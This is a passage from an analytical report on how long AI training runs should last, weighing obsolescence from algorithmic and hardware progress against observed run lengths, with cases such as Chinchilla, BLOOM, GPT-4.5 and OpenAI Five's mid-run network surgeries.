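It is still safer to train for too short a time than for too long. Training for 8.6 months when 15.6 would have been best yields 86% of the possible effective compute, while training for 15.6 months when 8.6 would have been best yields 80% and occupies the chips for seven months longer.

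All these lengths assume smooth progress, but progress in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues looks very uneven. Suppose a method that multiplies efficiency by J appears during a run, and a rival with an identical cluster starts using it that day. If a share r of the original run remains, the rival can finish on the same date with J × r times the original run's effective compute, so it wins whenever r is more than 1/J.

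If a 12-month run can't adopt a new method, the size of J determines how late that method can arrive and still let a rival catch up. With a 1.17-fold gain like SwiGLU's, the rival would have to start within the first seven weeks. With the Chinchilla correction's 3.7-fold gain, it could start almost nine months in. At 10²⁴ FLOP, where the formula gives an 18-fold gain, it could start with three weeks left. Scale-dependent discoveries therefore threaten the largest runs most, and the Chinchilla result did arrive while several very large models were in training.

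Runs that fall between such discoveries become obsolete more slowly. Without the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the reconstructed gain is only 2.7-fold. If that gain took the six years from 2017 to 2023, it was 1.18-fold a year, and the best run length between discoveries would be 26 months. But data probably keeps improving during these periods. Adding the 1.5-fold yearly gain from data in the experiment on Patel's website brings the best length back to about 14 months, or somewhat more if the gains overlap.

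Nobody knows in advance which kind of period a run will fall into. If large discoveries arrive at random, a developer who wants the best proportional result on average should plan using the discoveries' average contribution to the growth rate. For example, a fivefold discovery once every five years on average adds ln 5 / 5, or 0.32 a year, the same as steady progress of 1.38-fold a year. The best run length is then still 1/g, but outcomes vary much more. Most runs lose less to later starters than the average rate implies, while a few lose most of their value within months of starting.

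## How long training runs have lasted and how old their chips were

Most training runs have been much shorter than the best length of 5.7 to 8.6 months. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, trained for about two weeks, and the largest models of 2024 trained for about three months. But runs were getting longer, and in 2025 Epoch AI estimated when they would reach the limit.

### The trend and the crossing date

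Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI studied the 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute at release and for which they could estimate a run length. They fitted a line to the logarithm of run length against publication date and found that run length grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

To estimate when this line would reach the limit, they refitted it many times on random resamples of the 38 models. They paired each fit with a limit drawn at random to reflect uncertainty in the rates behind the 8.6-month figure. The median crossing date was May 2027, and 90% of the dates fell between August 2025 and September 2029.

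The individual run lengths look less like a steady climb. These are some of the larger language models in a list that Epoch AI publishes, which ends in July 2025:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 32 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 days |
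| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 days |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 days |

The list has four runs from 2024 and 2025 that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and all of them lasted between 89 and 104 days. Most of the growth in run length came earlier, between GPT-3 and the start of 2024. The four recent runs don't fit the trend well, but four runs within a single year are too few to establish that it has ended.

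Developers with fewer chips have done the longest language-model runs, apparently to make up for their smaller clusters. Grok 3's cluster did about as much computation in a day as Falcon-180B's did in six months. EXAONE 4.0 trained for six weeks longer than Grok 3 but used less than 1% as much compute.

The crossing date therefore depends heavily on where the line starts. A line that grows 1.4 times a year and reaches 8.6 months in May 2027 would have been at about four months in February 2025, when Grok 3 came out. Grok 3 took 90 days to train. Starting the line there and keeping the same growth rate moves the crossing to about April 2028.

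The growth rate also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI finds that run length grew by a factor of only 1.2 a year among all notable models since 2010, excluding fine-tuned ones. At that rate, runs that lasted 90 days in early 2025 would reach the 8.6-month limit around the end of 2030. If the largest runs have levelled off at three months, they won't reach it.

### What missing data could do to the trend

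Resampling the 38 models shows how much the result depends on chance differences between them, but it can't correct for missing models. The direction of that error depends on which developers stop publishing. If every leading company keeps training for 90 days, but half of them stop publishing and are replaced in the data by developers with small clusters and 180-day runs, the geometric mean run length rises from 90 to 127 days. Over three years, that would look like growth of 12% a year, even though no developer had lengthened its runs. If the companies that stop publishing are instead the ones with the longest runs, the measured trend is too flat.

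Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the criteria and the set of companies also changed. Training compute was among the subjects the companies revealed least about. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, gave a figure for its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

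Open models are only slightly better documented on this point. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 releases of models that anyone can download. Only two met the criterion for reporting how long development took, and only two met the criterion for reporting the compute of the final training run. The criteria are strict, and some of the other developers gave partial figures, such as total chip-hours. Run length can be calculated from chip-hours only if the developer also reports how many chips it used at a time.

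Even with complete logs, the length of a training run depends on what is counted. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, measures training time from the logs of each run. It leaves out the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran small experiments or waited for chips. When several specialised versions of a model trained side by side, it counts only the longest path. By that measure, post-training for the largest model took 13.3 days. A developer worried about obsolescence should include the gaps, because choices made early in the run keep getting more out of date during them.

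### Runs in 2026

Developers' documents from 2026 describe runs lasting three weeks to three months. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 23 days of pre-training on up to 512 chips, followed by a week of further training on 64 chips and 20 hours on longer texts. The 30-billion-parameter model in *No Second Run* trained on 11.8 trillion tokens, and the team completed that run and its two pilot runs within three months.

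These runs give no sign that training runs are still getting longer, but they are small by current standards. Grok 3 used about 6,000 times as much compute as EngGPT2's pre-training, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now do. The best evidence on very large runs is still the group from 2024 and early 2025, which suggests that growth in run length had paused at about three months.

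### How old the chips were

The model behind the limit assumes that a developer who waits will buy better chips. Gabrieli tested this assumption in *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* (2023). He combined several of Epoch AI's datasets into a list of 746 training runs, but discarded most because their lengths were missing, which left 95.

The average run used a chip that had come out 2.54 years earlier. Gabrieli estimates that using old chips roughly halved the computing speed developers got for their money. The chips were no newer in more serious projects, averaging 2.53 years old in runs of more than 100 hours and 3 years old in runs of more than 10²⁰ FLOP.

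In 2026, models were trained on both new and old chips. EngGPT2 was trained on A100s, which came out in 2020. The K2-Horizon team used H200s, which reached customers in 2024, in servers of the same design it had used for its previous model. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 400-billion-parameter model on 2,048 "brand new" B300s.

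Their experience suggests one reason others wait. The chips failed intermittently until new firmware arrived. Early versions of the training software didn't fully support the B300, and some later versions made it slower, so the team had to try successive releases to find one that worked well. A new chip's price-performance on paper doesn't include this work. Developers may also choose older chips because they already have them or can rent them cheaply enough. EngGPT2's entire training cost about €500,000 at an assumed €2 per chip-hour.

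Old chips are less of a problem for the calculation than they seem. Suppose a developer always uses chips that are d years old. Its effective compute is then

E(S) = E₀ e^(−g_H d) × e^(gS) × (T − S),

where g_H is the growth rate for chips. The new factor, e^(−g_H d), doesn't depend on the start date S, so the best run length is still 1/g. With d at 2.54 years and the 2022 growth rate for chips, the developer gets about half as much computation for its money, which matches Gabrieli's estimate, but it gains just as much as anyone else by waiting.

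If the developer keeps the same cluster for years, waiting brings only better algorithms. The best run length is then 10.9 months instead of 8.6 if algorithms improve threefold a year. Gabrieli's averages don't show whether developers stay a constant lag behind the newest chips or keep a cluster as it ages, but at that rate of progress it is under a year in both cases.

### The trade-off that didn't show up

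If developers traded run length against chip quality, longer runs in a given year should have started earlier and used worse chips. Gabrieli found this relationship only in 2016, a year for which he had just four runs.

This effect was hard to detect because it was small compared with the variation in the chips developers used. At the growth rate Sevilla and colleagues used for chips, a run that starts three months earlier gives up only about 7% in price-performance. The developers in the data were giving up about half by choosing old chips. The lack of a relationship better supports the weaker claim that waiting for chips mattered much less to these developers than which chips they could get.

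Gabrieli also found that longer runs performed far more computation per dollar. Among the longer and larger runs, length explained about 85% of the variation. He took this as a sign that developers weren't trying to maximise computation per dollar, because most could have got more by training for longer.

The relationship is mostly built into the calculation. Gabrieli estimated each run's computation as the chips' top speed times 30% times the run length, and its cost as the full purchase price of the chips. The number of chips cancels out, which leaves

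FLOP per dollar = 0.3 × (top speed / price) × run length.

Run lengths in the data varied by several orders of magnitude and price-performance by much less, so a strong correlation was almost certain, as Gabrieli partly acknowledged. He is right that most runs were far too short to be optimal in this model. But the comparison counts the price of the chips as a cost of a one-week run, even though the chips would keep working for years, so it is weak evidence about whether short runs wasted money.

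The most direct evidence of how developers chose run lengths comes from Gabrieli, who emailed many AI researchers to ask. Many didn't reply, and many of those who did said they couldn't discuss it. The members of EleutherAI who answered said that they and other researchers they knew of generally didn't try to maximise computation per dollar and gave little thought to delaying a run for better hardware. The sample is small and unusual, but nothing in the data contradicts their account. Gabrieli was more than 95% confident that the model fails to describe developers' past decisions, and 85% confident that this will continue.

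### What agreement with an upper bound can prove

The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months. When Gabrieli wrote, the versions of the model with updated rates gave limits of 5.4, 9.1, 10.0 and 42.6 months, depending on what they counted as improving. He concluded that the data ruled out the shortest limit and agreed with the others. (Epoch AI's current list has OpenAI Five, a game-playing system from 2019, at nearly ten months.)

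A run can go slightly past the best length with little loss, so "ruled out" is too strong. If the best length is 5.4 months, a six-month run loses less than 1% of its effective compute, which no competitor would notice. Only a run two or three times the best length loses enough to test the model that predicts that length.

In his later comment, Sevilla conceded that developers mostly weigh improvement against delay, but he still defended the original argument as a compelling upper bound on run length. He wrote that training runs for notable models had lengthened by about 30% a year over the previous decade, and that large runs such as Llama 3's took up to 90 days. If that trend continued, runs would reach nine months by the end of the decade, and the limit would start to matter around then.

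This is a logically sound reply to Gabrieli, since developers can lose to competitors by running too long whether or not they know the formula. But it also means that the data so far barely test the limit. Runs that stay under a limit are strong evidence for it only if they would otherwise have exceeded it, and when the largest runs last three months, they fit a limit of five years as well as one of 8.6 months.

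Better evidence for the limit would be run lengths that grew for years and then levelled off between six months and a year, at companies that could have trained for longer. A two-year run that produced a leading model against rivals with similar budgets would be strong evidence against the limit.

The largest runs seem to have leveled off at three months, well below the limit, so something else probably kept them from running longer. In the simple model, a 90-day run gets only 66% of the best possible effective compute if the best length is 8.6 months, and 84% if it is 5.7 months. Companies that can reuse their chips afterwards lose much less, and they release their model months earlier. Gabrieli's objection about reusable chips and Sevilla's remark about late releases both fit a three-month run better than the original formula does.

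### If runs stop getting longer

A training run can use more compute because it has more chips, faster chips or more time. Epoch AI measured how each of these grew among the largest models from 2018 onwards. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and run length by 1.53. Together, these multiply compute by about 3.6 a year, and longer runs account for about a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Measured directly, total compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. The figures differ because each kind of data is missing for different models.

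If run length stays constant and the other two trends continue, compute grows by a factor of only 2.4 a year. After three years, the largest run would have a little over a quarter of the compute it would have had on the old trend. To stay on the old trend, developers would have to multiply the number of chips in a run by 2.6 each year instead of 1.7.

Longer runs couldn't have supplied a third of the growth in training compute for much longer. Extending a run from three months to 8.6 months gives a one-time 2.9-fold increase in compute. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, that equals about nine months of growth.

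Developers have already increased training compute at least once by using a larger cluster instead of a much longer run. Grok 3 used about nine times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which came out seven months earlier, but its training run was only one day longer. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. That is close to the 3.6-fold annual growth needed to keep training compute on its earlier trend without longer runs.

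The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so training runs can outgrow it only by taking a larger share. They have some room to do so, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But the companies also need their chips to answer users' queries and run experiments.

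According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. He thought such a run would have been "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI instead released GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

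Spreading the same run over 8.6 months would have cut the number of chips needed at any one time to about a sixth, though the total chip-time would have been the same. The article reports intense market pressure on OpenAI to release a better model soon, and reasoning training offered cheaper gains. Neither the limit nor a shortage of chips fully explains why nobody is known to have tried the longer run.

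A developer can also spread a run over several sites. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes this as less efficient than training in one place, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a single enormous building.

That wait can be long. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, while buying up to a billion dollars' worth takes about half a year. A new data centre costing around $3 billion takes one to two years and a very large one two to three, although xAI built the first phase of Colossus, where it trained Grok 3, in 122 days. As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and releasing the model. Epoch AI expected these delays to slow investment and push a trillion-dollar cluster back from about 2030 to 2035. Spending had shown no sign of slowing by November 2026, when Epoch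 AI estimated that it was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic.

The same rule gives a rough comparison between a longer run and a larger cluster. Suppose a developer with a three-month run wants 2.9 times as much compute. It can keep its cluster and train for 8.6 months, which delays the model by 5.6 months. Or it can keep the run at three months and build a cluster 2.9 times as large, which by the rule also takes about 5.6 months longer.

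Both models come out on the same day, but the developer who builds a larger cluster can choose its methods 5.6 months later. If algorithms improve threefold a year, choosing later gives it 1.7 times as much effective compute, and it can also use the larger cluster to train its next model. The rule may overstate the delay, which would make building even better. But building takes nearly three times as many chips, and a developer who can't afford them has to train for longer.

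## Models overtaken by later or cheaper ones

Most of the largest language models trained for about three months or less, well under the limit, and later models still overtook several of them within half a year. In the best-documented cases, better methods were often part of the reason, but it is hard to show that the length of the run was.

### Chinchilla, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG

DeepMind trained its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher partly on web pages it collected in November 2020. The model card in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) dates Gopher to December 2020, so the run probably took less than two months. DeepMind published Gopher a year later, in December 2021, and its own researchers overtook it less than four months after that.

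For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 smaller models and concluded that Gopher was about four times too large for its compute. They tested this by training the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, but on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher. It was also much cheaper to use because it had a quarter of the parameters.

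Both models used the same amount of compute, so extra hardware can't explain the difference. A fault in Gopher's training may explain a little of it. DeepMind later found that it had stored the parameters in a number format too imprecise to record many of the small adjustments, so parts of the network had stopped learning.

Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, was even further from the Chinchilla ratio. It had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Smith, Patwary and colleagues describe the training in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). They used web snapshots up to January 2021, and the model came out that October. Their batch size and step times imply a run of 35 to 48 days, close to the 32 days in Epoch AI's list.

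The Megatron-Turing NLG run ended at least five months before Chinchilla appeared. Chinchilla did better with two-thirds of the compute and about an eighth of the parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute used for Megatron-Turing NLG could have trained a model of about 85 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens.

Earlier results had hinted that size alone was no longer helping much. DeepMind noticed that GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters, scored within 1.5 points of one another on two common-sense tests.

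Algorithmic progress was clearly the main cause here, but neither run was long. Cutting a five-week run to three weeks would not have saved Megatron-Turing NLG. Its developers would have had to wait until spring 2022, or find the mistake themselves. (Chinchilla's ratio is no longer the last word either. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some developers now go far beyond it to get small models that are cheap to run.)

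### BLOOM, a run that overlapped the discovery

BLOOM came from BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers with a grant of time on a French public supercomputer. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team planned the model. The team had a fixed budget of a million hours on A100 chips and chose the model's size from small test runs, whose results agreed with OpenAI's older advice.

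*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's final training run took about three and a half months on 384 chips. A model card reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023) is dated 6 July 2022, when the model had seen 366 billion tokens. Counting back from that date puts the start in March 2022, at most a few weeks before the Chinchilla paper came out on 29 March.

The BLOOM team couldn't shrink its 176-billion-parameter model once training had started. It could only train the model for longer, so it added 25 billion tokens of repeated text to the planned 341 billion, an increase of 7%. At Chinchilla's ratio, the same compute would have suited a model of about 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens.

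A rival with an identical cluster who started on 29 March would have had about 85% of BLOOM's training time left. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the efficiency gain at 1.75-fold for models like GPT-2 and 4-fold for Google's much larger PaLM, which suggests a gain of roughly threefold at BLOOM's scale. The rival would therefore have finished on the same day as BLOOM with about 2.5 times the effective compute. Of these cases, BLOOM comes closest to being obsolete in the strict sense, outcompeted by a later start of equal cost.

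However, BigScience's dataset held only 341 billion tokens, so a Chinchilla-style run would have had to go through it more than three times. BigScience also wanted a public model that worked in 46 languages, and in the team's tests with a small model, training on many languages lowered the average English score from 41.7 to 38.6. An English benchmark would therefore make BLOOM's methods look more outdated than they were.

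### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, a little over five months later. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about a sixth as much, though it labels the second figure speculative. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4.5 gets 137.7 and GPT-5 gets 150.0.

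GPT-4.5 was already behind when it came out. OpenAI's own reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.8. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scores 139.9 and used less than 1% of GPT-4.5's training compute, although the margins of error overlap. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. He called this "a big disaster" from the company's perspective.

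Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to advances in post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark.

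So algorithmic progress probably was the main cause, but the progress was in post-training. In principle, OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, suitable training data was scarce, and the company was under pressure from competitors. This weakens the earlier argument that better post-training helps early and late starters equally, since a very large network may be slower to benefit.

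GPT-5 was also cheaper only in its final training run, not counting experiments. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall. It also notes that if a large model generates training data for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute arguably belongs to both. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether GPT-4.5 generated training data for GPT-5.

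Reasoning training was also partly a one-off shortcut. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up the compute for it tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would soon stop being a small part of the compute budget, and further gains would take as much compute as they do in pre-training.

None of this settles whether GPT-4.5's run was too long. OpenAI does not appear to have published when either run began or ended.

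### Behemoth, Llama 3.1 and Grok 4

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth looks like a similar case, but there is too little public evidence to tell whether it fell short because competitors used better methods, because its own training recipe was poor, or both. Epoch AI says only that it used more than three times GPT-4's compute and didn't clearly outperform the best models from competing companies.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after a training run that took 89 days and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, used less than a tenth of the compute and scored slightly higher (133.1 against 129.1), though the margins of error overlap.

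Part of DeepSeek's advantage came from its mixture-of-experts design, which runs only some of the network for each token, whereas Llama 3.1 405B runs all of it. Google had built a large mixture-of-experts model, GLaM, in 2021, so Meta could have chosen this design for Llama 3.1 without waiting.

The best candidate from 2026 is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January. Epoch AI gives it a score of 148.2, compared with 147.4 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. The scores are too close to rank the two models, but Grok 4 is estimated to have used 86 times as much training compute (5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5). The Grok 4 estimate is speculative. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", which would make Grok 4 unusually easy to match with less compute.

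### Why a few pairs can't give a rate

The last column below gives a yearly rate of progress for these pairs, but it is calculated by assuming that better methods account for the whole saving in compute and that progress continues at the same pace for a year.

| Overtaken or matched model | Later model | Time between them | Saving in training compute | Implied yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
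| Megatron-Turing NLG | Chinchilla | 5–6 months | 1.5-fold | About 2.4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | 5 months | 12-fold | About 300-fold |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | 5 months | 6-fold | About 50-fold |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 7 months | 86-fold | About 3,000-fold |

Comparing these pairs of models can imply that algorithms improve 3,000-fold a year, which is implausible. The figures are so high because the pairs match expensive models that disappointed with efficient ones that succeeded. Part of the gap existed before the later model's developers did anything new.

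People also remember the models that were overtaken quickly, but GPT-4 lasted longer. In Epoch AI's index, no other company's model seems to have passed it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, almost a year after GPT-4's release. Transformer reports that leaked data studied by SemiAnalysis suggest OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. Llama 3.1 405B trained for about as long but was roughly level with existing rivals when it came out.

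These cases show that a model can be overtaken within months by one trained with much less compute. To show that long runs are the cause, someone would have to compare all the large models from a period, including those that kept their lead, and check whether models with longer runs were overtaken sooner after adjusting for compute. That would be difficult because so few run lengths are published.

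### How long a model stays competitive

Epoch AI has a less selective measure, which tracks the whole frontier. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, it calculated how long it had been since the best model of any kind was no better than that day's best open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The average was four months. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

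The test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up unless the older model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, so the true lag may be longer. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI eight and a half months.

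Companies replace their own models even faster. OpenAI released four successors to GPT-5 between August 2025 and April 2026 (5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5), one every two months on average. Anthropic released four successors to Claude Opus 4, up to Opus 4.7, at average intervals of under three months.

A model can keep earning money after a better one appears, because not all customers switch. GPT-4o powered ChatGPT from mid-2024 into 2025, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out within six weeks of it and scores slightly higher.

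A new version also doesn't always need a new pre-training run. DeepSeek kept building on the network it had trained for V3. Between V3 in December 2024 and V3.2 a year later, the model's score rose by 13 points, more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, while Epoch AI's estimate of total training compute rose by only 27%. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, so the original pre-training had supported its main models for 16 months. For a developer deciding how long to pre-train, the lifetime of the pre-trained network matters more than how long one version stays on sale.

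### Why a short lead makes a long run harder to repay

By the earlier calculation, a run of twice the best length reaches its result 2.6 months later than a well-timed run could have. That delay would hardly matter for a product with a five-year life, but it is more than half of a four-month lead.

If a developer's three-month training run produces a model that stays competitive for four months, the revenue from each of those months has to cover three-quarters of a month of training, plus the cost of answering users. If the developer instead trains for 8.6 months, with the same start date, cluster and methods, the model gets 2.9 times as much compute and comes out 5.6 months later.

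How much longer rivals take to match the bigger model depends on how fast they are progressing. If their training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and their methods improve threefold, their effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year, and they need only five more months to match the extra compute. The longer run adds more than five months of training, so the model's lead shrinks to 3.4 months. Each month of lead then takes two and a half months of training, more than three times as much as with the short run.

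The long run looks better if rivals progress more slowly. Epoch AI points out that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If rivals' compute didn't grow and only their methods improved, by threefold a year, rivals would need eleven and a half months to make up for the extra compute. The long run would then give a lead of almost ten months, and each month of lead would have to cover the cost of 0.87 months of training. That is only slightly worse than the short run's 0.75, and a developer who can charge more for a better model might reasonably prefer the long run.

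## Whether a run can adopt new methods while it is under way

The 8.6-month limit applies to a run that keeps its original methods to the end. How far it applies to other runs depends on how much a partly trained network can benefit from new methods. The best-documented attempt to change methods during a run is OpenAI Five, which trained for almost ten months while its developers altered it more than twenty times.

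### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a neural network that learned to play the video game Dota 2, mostly by playing against itself. In *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, OpenAI (2018) wrote that it usually trained each major revision of a system from scratch. By August 2018, it was instead passing trained parameters from one revision of OpenAI Five to the next.

Restarting training after every change would have been too expensive, according to OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), because training a strong player took months and the team changed something important every week or two. The team kept giving the network new information about the game and new actions to choose from, and the game's publisher kept releasing new versions with different rules.

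The run began on 30 June 2018. In late August the team doubled the size of the network's main memory layer, raising the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million. OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, a major tournament that month. *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that most of the project's chips were already training this one model, so the only way to give it more compute was to train for longer.

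More changes followed through the winter, and the last update to the game came eight days before OpenAI Five played OG, the reigning world champions, on 13 April 2019. OpenAI Five won by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public before OpenAI switched it off on 22 April, and won 99.4% of them, counting games that its opponents abandoned.

Those ten months included restarts and returns to earlier checkpoints, and the training itself took about 180 days. By the match with OG, the run had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the total was about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, a third of what SmolLM3 used. This total includes only the computation used to adjust the parameters, which was about 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went on playing the games.

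### How a surgery works

OpenAI called each change a surgery. The team edited a saved checkpoint so that the new network would play exactly as well as the old one, then resumed training.

Suppose one layer turns an input x into y, and the next layer turns y into z:

y = W₁x + B₁

z = W₂y + B₂

The Ws and Bs are tables of parameters. To widen the first layer, the team added rows of random numbers to W₁ and B₁, so that the layer produced some extra outputs, r, alongside y. It also added columns of zeros to W₂. The next layer then computed

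z = W₂y + 0 × r + B₂

which equals the old z. When training resumed, it moved the zeros to other values wherever the extra outputs turned out to be useful. The new rows had to be random because identical units would receive identical adjustments and never learn different things. New information about the game entered in the same way, with zeros for the parameters that multiplied it.

Some changes had no exact solution, such as enlarging the main memory layer. This layer feeds its output back into itself, so random values in its new half would disturb the old half, while zeros would leave the new units identical. The team instead used small random values, making them as large as possible without noticeably lowering the network's skill.

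New actions caused a different problem. A hand-written script had controlled when a dead hero paid to return to the game. When the team gave this decision to the network, its choices were poor at first, and it then adapted its whole strategy to games in which every player chose poorly. The team learned to introduce such changes in a few training games and slowly extend them to all.

Removing parts of the network was much harder than adding them, because removing parameters usually changes what the network computes. The team therefore kept obsolete inputs and fixed them at constant values. One abandoned experiment left behind 128 parameters that served no purpose. A team member later found that with these set to zero, the network won about 55% of its games against the unedited version, an improvement that months of training had not produced.

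### What Rerun cost

After the run ended, OpenAI trained a second network, called Rerun, from scratch, using the final architecture and game version and settings based on what OpenAI had learned. Rerun took two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, and reached a win rate of over 98% against the final OpenAI Five. (Its end date is given as both 12 June and 12 July 2019, but only the second fits a two-month run that began on 18 May.) OpenAI stopped Rerun while it was still improving, whereas the old network had levelled off at a lower skill.

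So the 770 petaflop/s-days used to train OpenAI Five produced a weaker agent than 150 used in a fresh run. Surgery doesn't explain all of this difference. Much of the original compute went to earlier versions of the game and the network, and some went to experiments with settings, including a frantic series of changes to the learning rate just before The International. The only sign that the run's history did lasting damage is that it levelled off at a lower skill than the fresh run, and this comes from a single comparison between two runs whose settings also differed.

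To finish in time for the match, a new two-month run would have had to begin in mid-February 2019. By then, the team had already made every major change it lists except the game update of 5 April. Someone with OpenAI's February setup could therefore have started from scratch, used about a fifth of the compute, and probably had a stronger player by match day. OpenAI Five comes close to being obsolete in the strict sense, like run A in the earlier example.

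But no such rival existed, because OpenAI had learned the setup from the long run itself. Surgery also gave the team a player that was always strong enough to test features that matter only in skilled play. By OpenAI's naive estimate, retraining after each of about twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10. The sensible policy was probably to keep altering the network while the setup was changing and to restart training once the setup had settled.

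Training in the restarted run unexpectedly declined when one item, the Divine Rapier, was available from the beginning. The original run had added the item late and avoided the problem.

### Growing a language model

Language-model researchers use a similar operation called model growth, in which they make a trained network wider or deeper and continue training it. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models of 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Doubling the number of parameters gave the most reliable gains over starting from scratch. Beyond some larger growth factor, starting from the old network no longer helped.

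The advantage also faded with longer training, and was clearest when the grown model was trained on no more than 20 tokens per parameter. Modern runs such as SmolLM3's, which used about 3,700 tokens per parameter, are far outside the range where growth looked best. The experiments also favored growth by not counting the compute used to train the original small model.

Mallik and colleagues also questioned surgery's aim of leaving the network's function intact. Their method multiplies the old parameters by 0.4, sets the new ones to zero and then adds noise to all of them. This disrupts the network at first, but the network soon did better than one grown with Net2Net, a function-preserving method of the kind OpenAI used. In their language model experiments, networks trained from scratch caught up with the Net2Net ones by the end of training.

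*Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) likewise found that preserving a model's function at the moment of growth doesn't reliably predict which model will be best later. This might partly explain why OpenAI Five levelled off, though nobody has tested that.

The limit on growth may depend on whether a network is made wider or deeper. Mallik and colleagues only widened their networks. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) reports significant speed-ups from growing networks of zero or one layer into a 60-layer model with 7 billion parameters.

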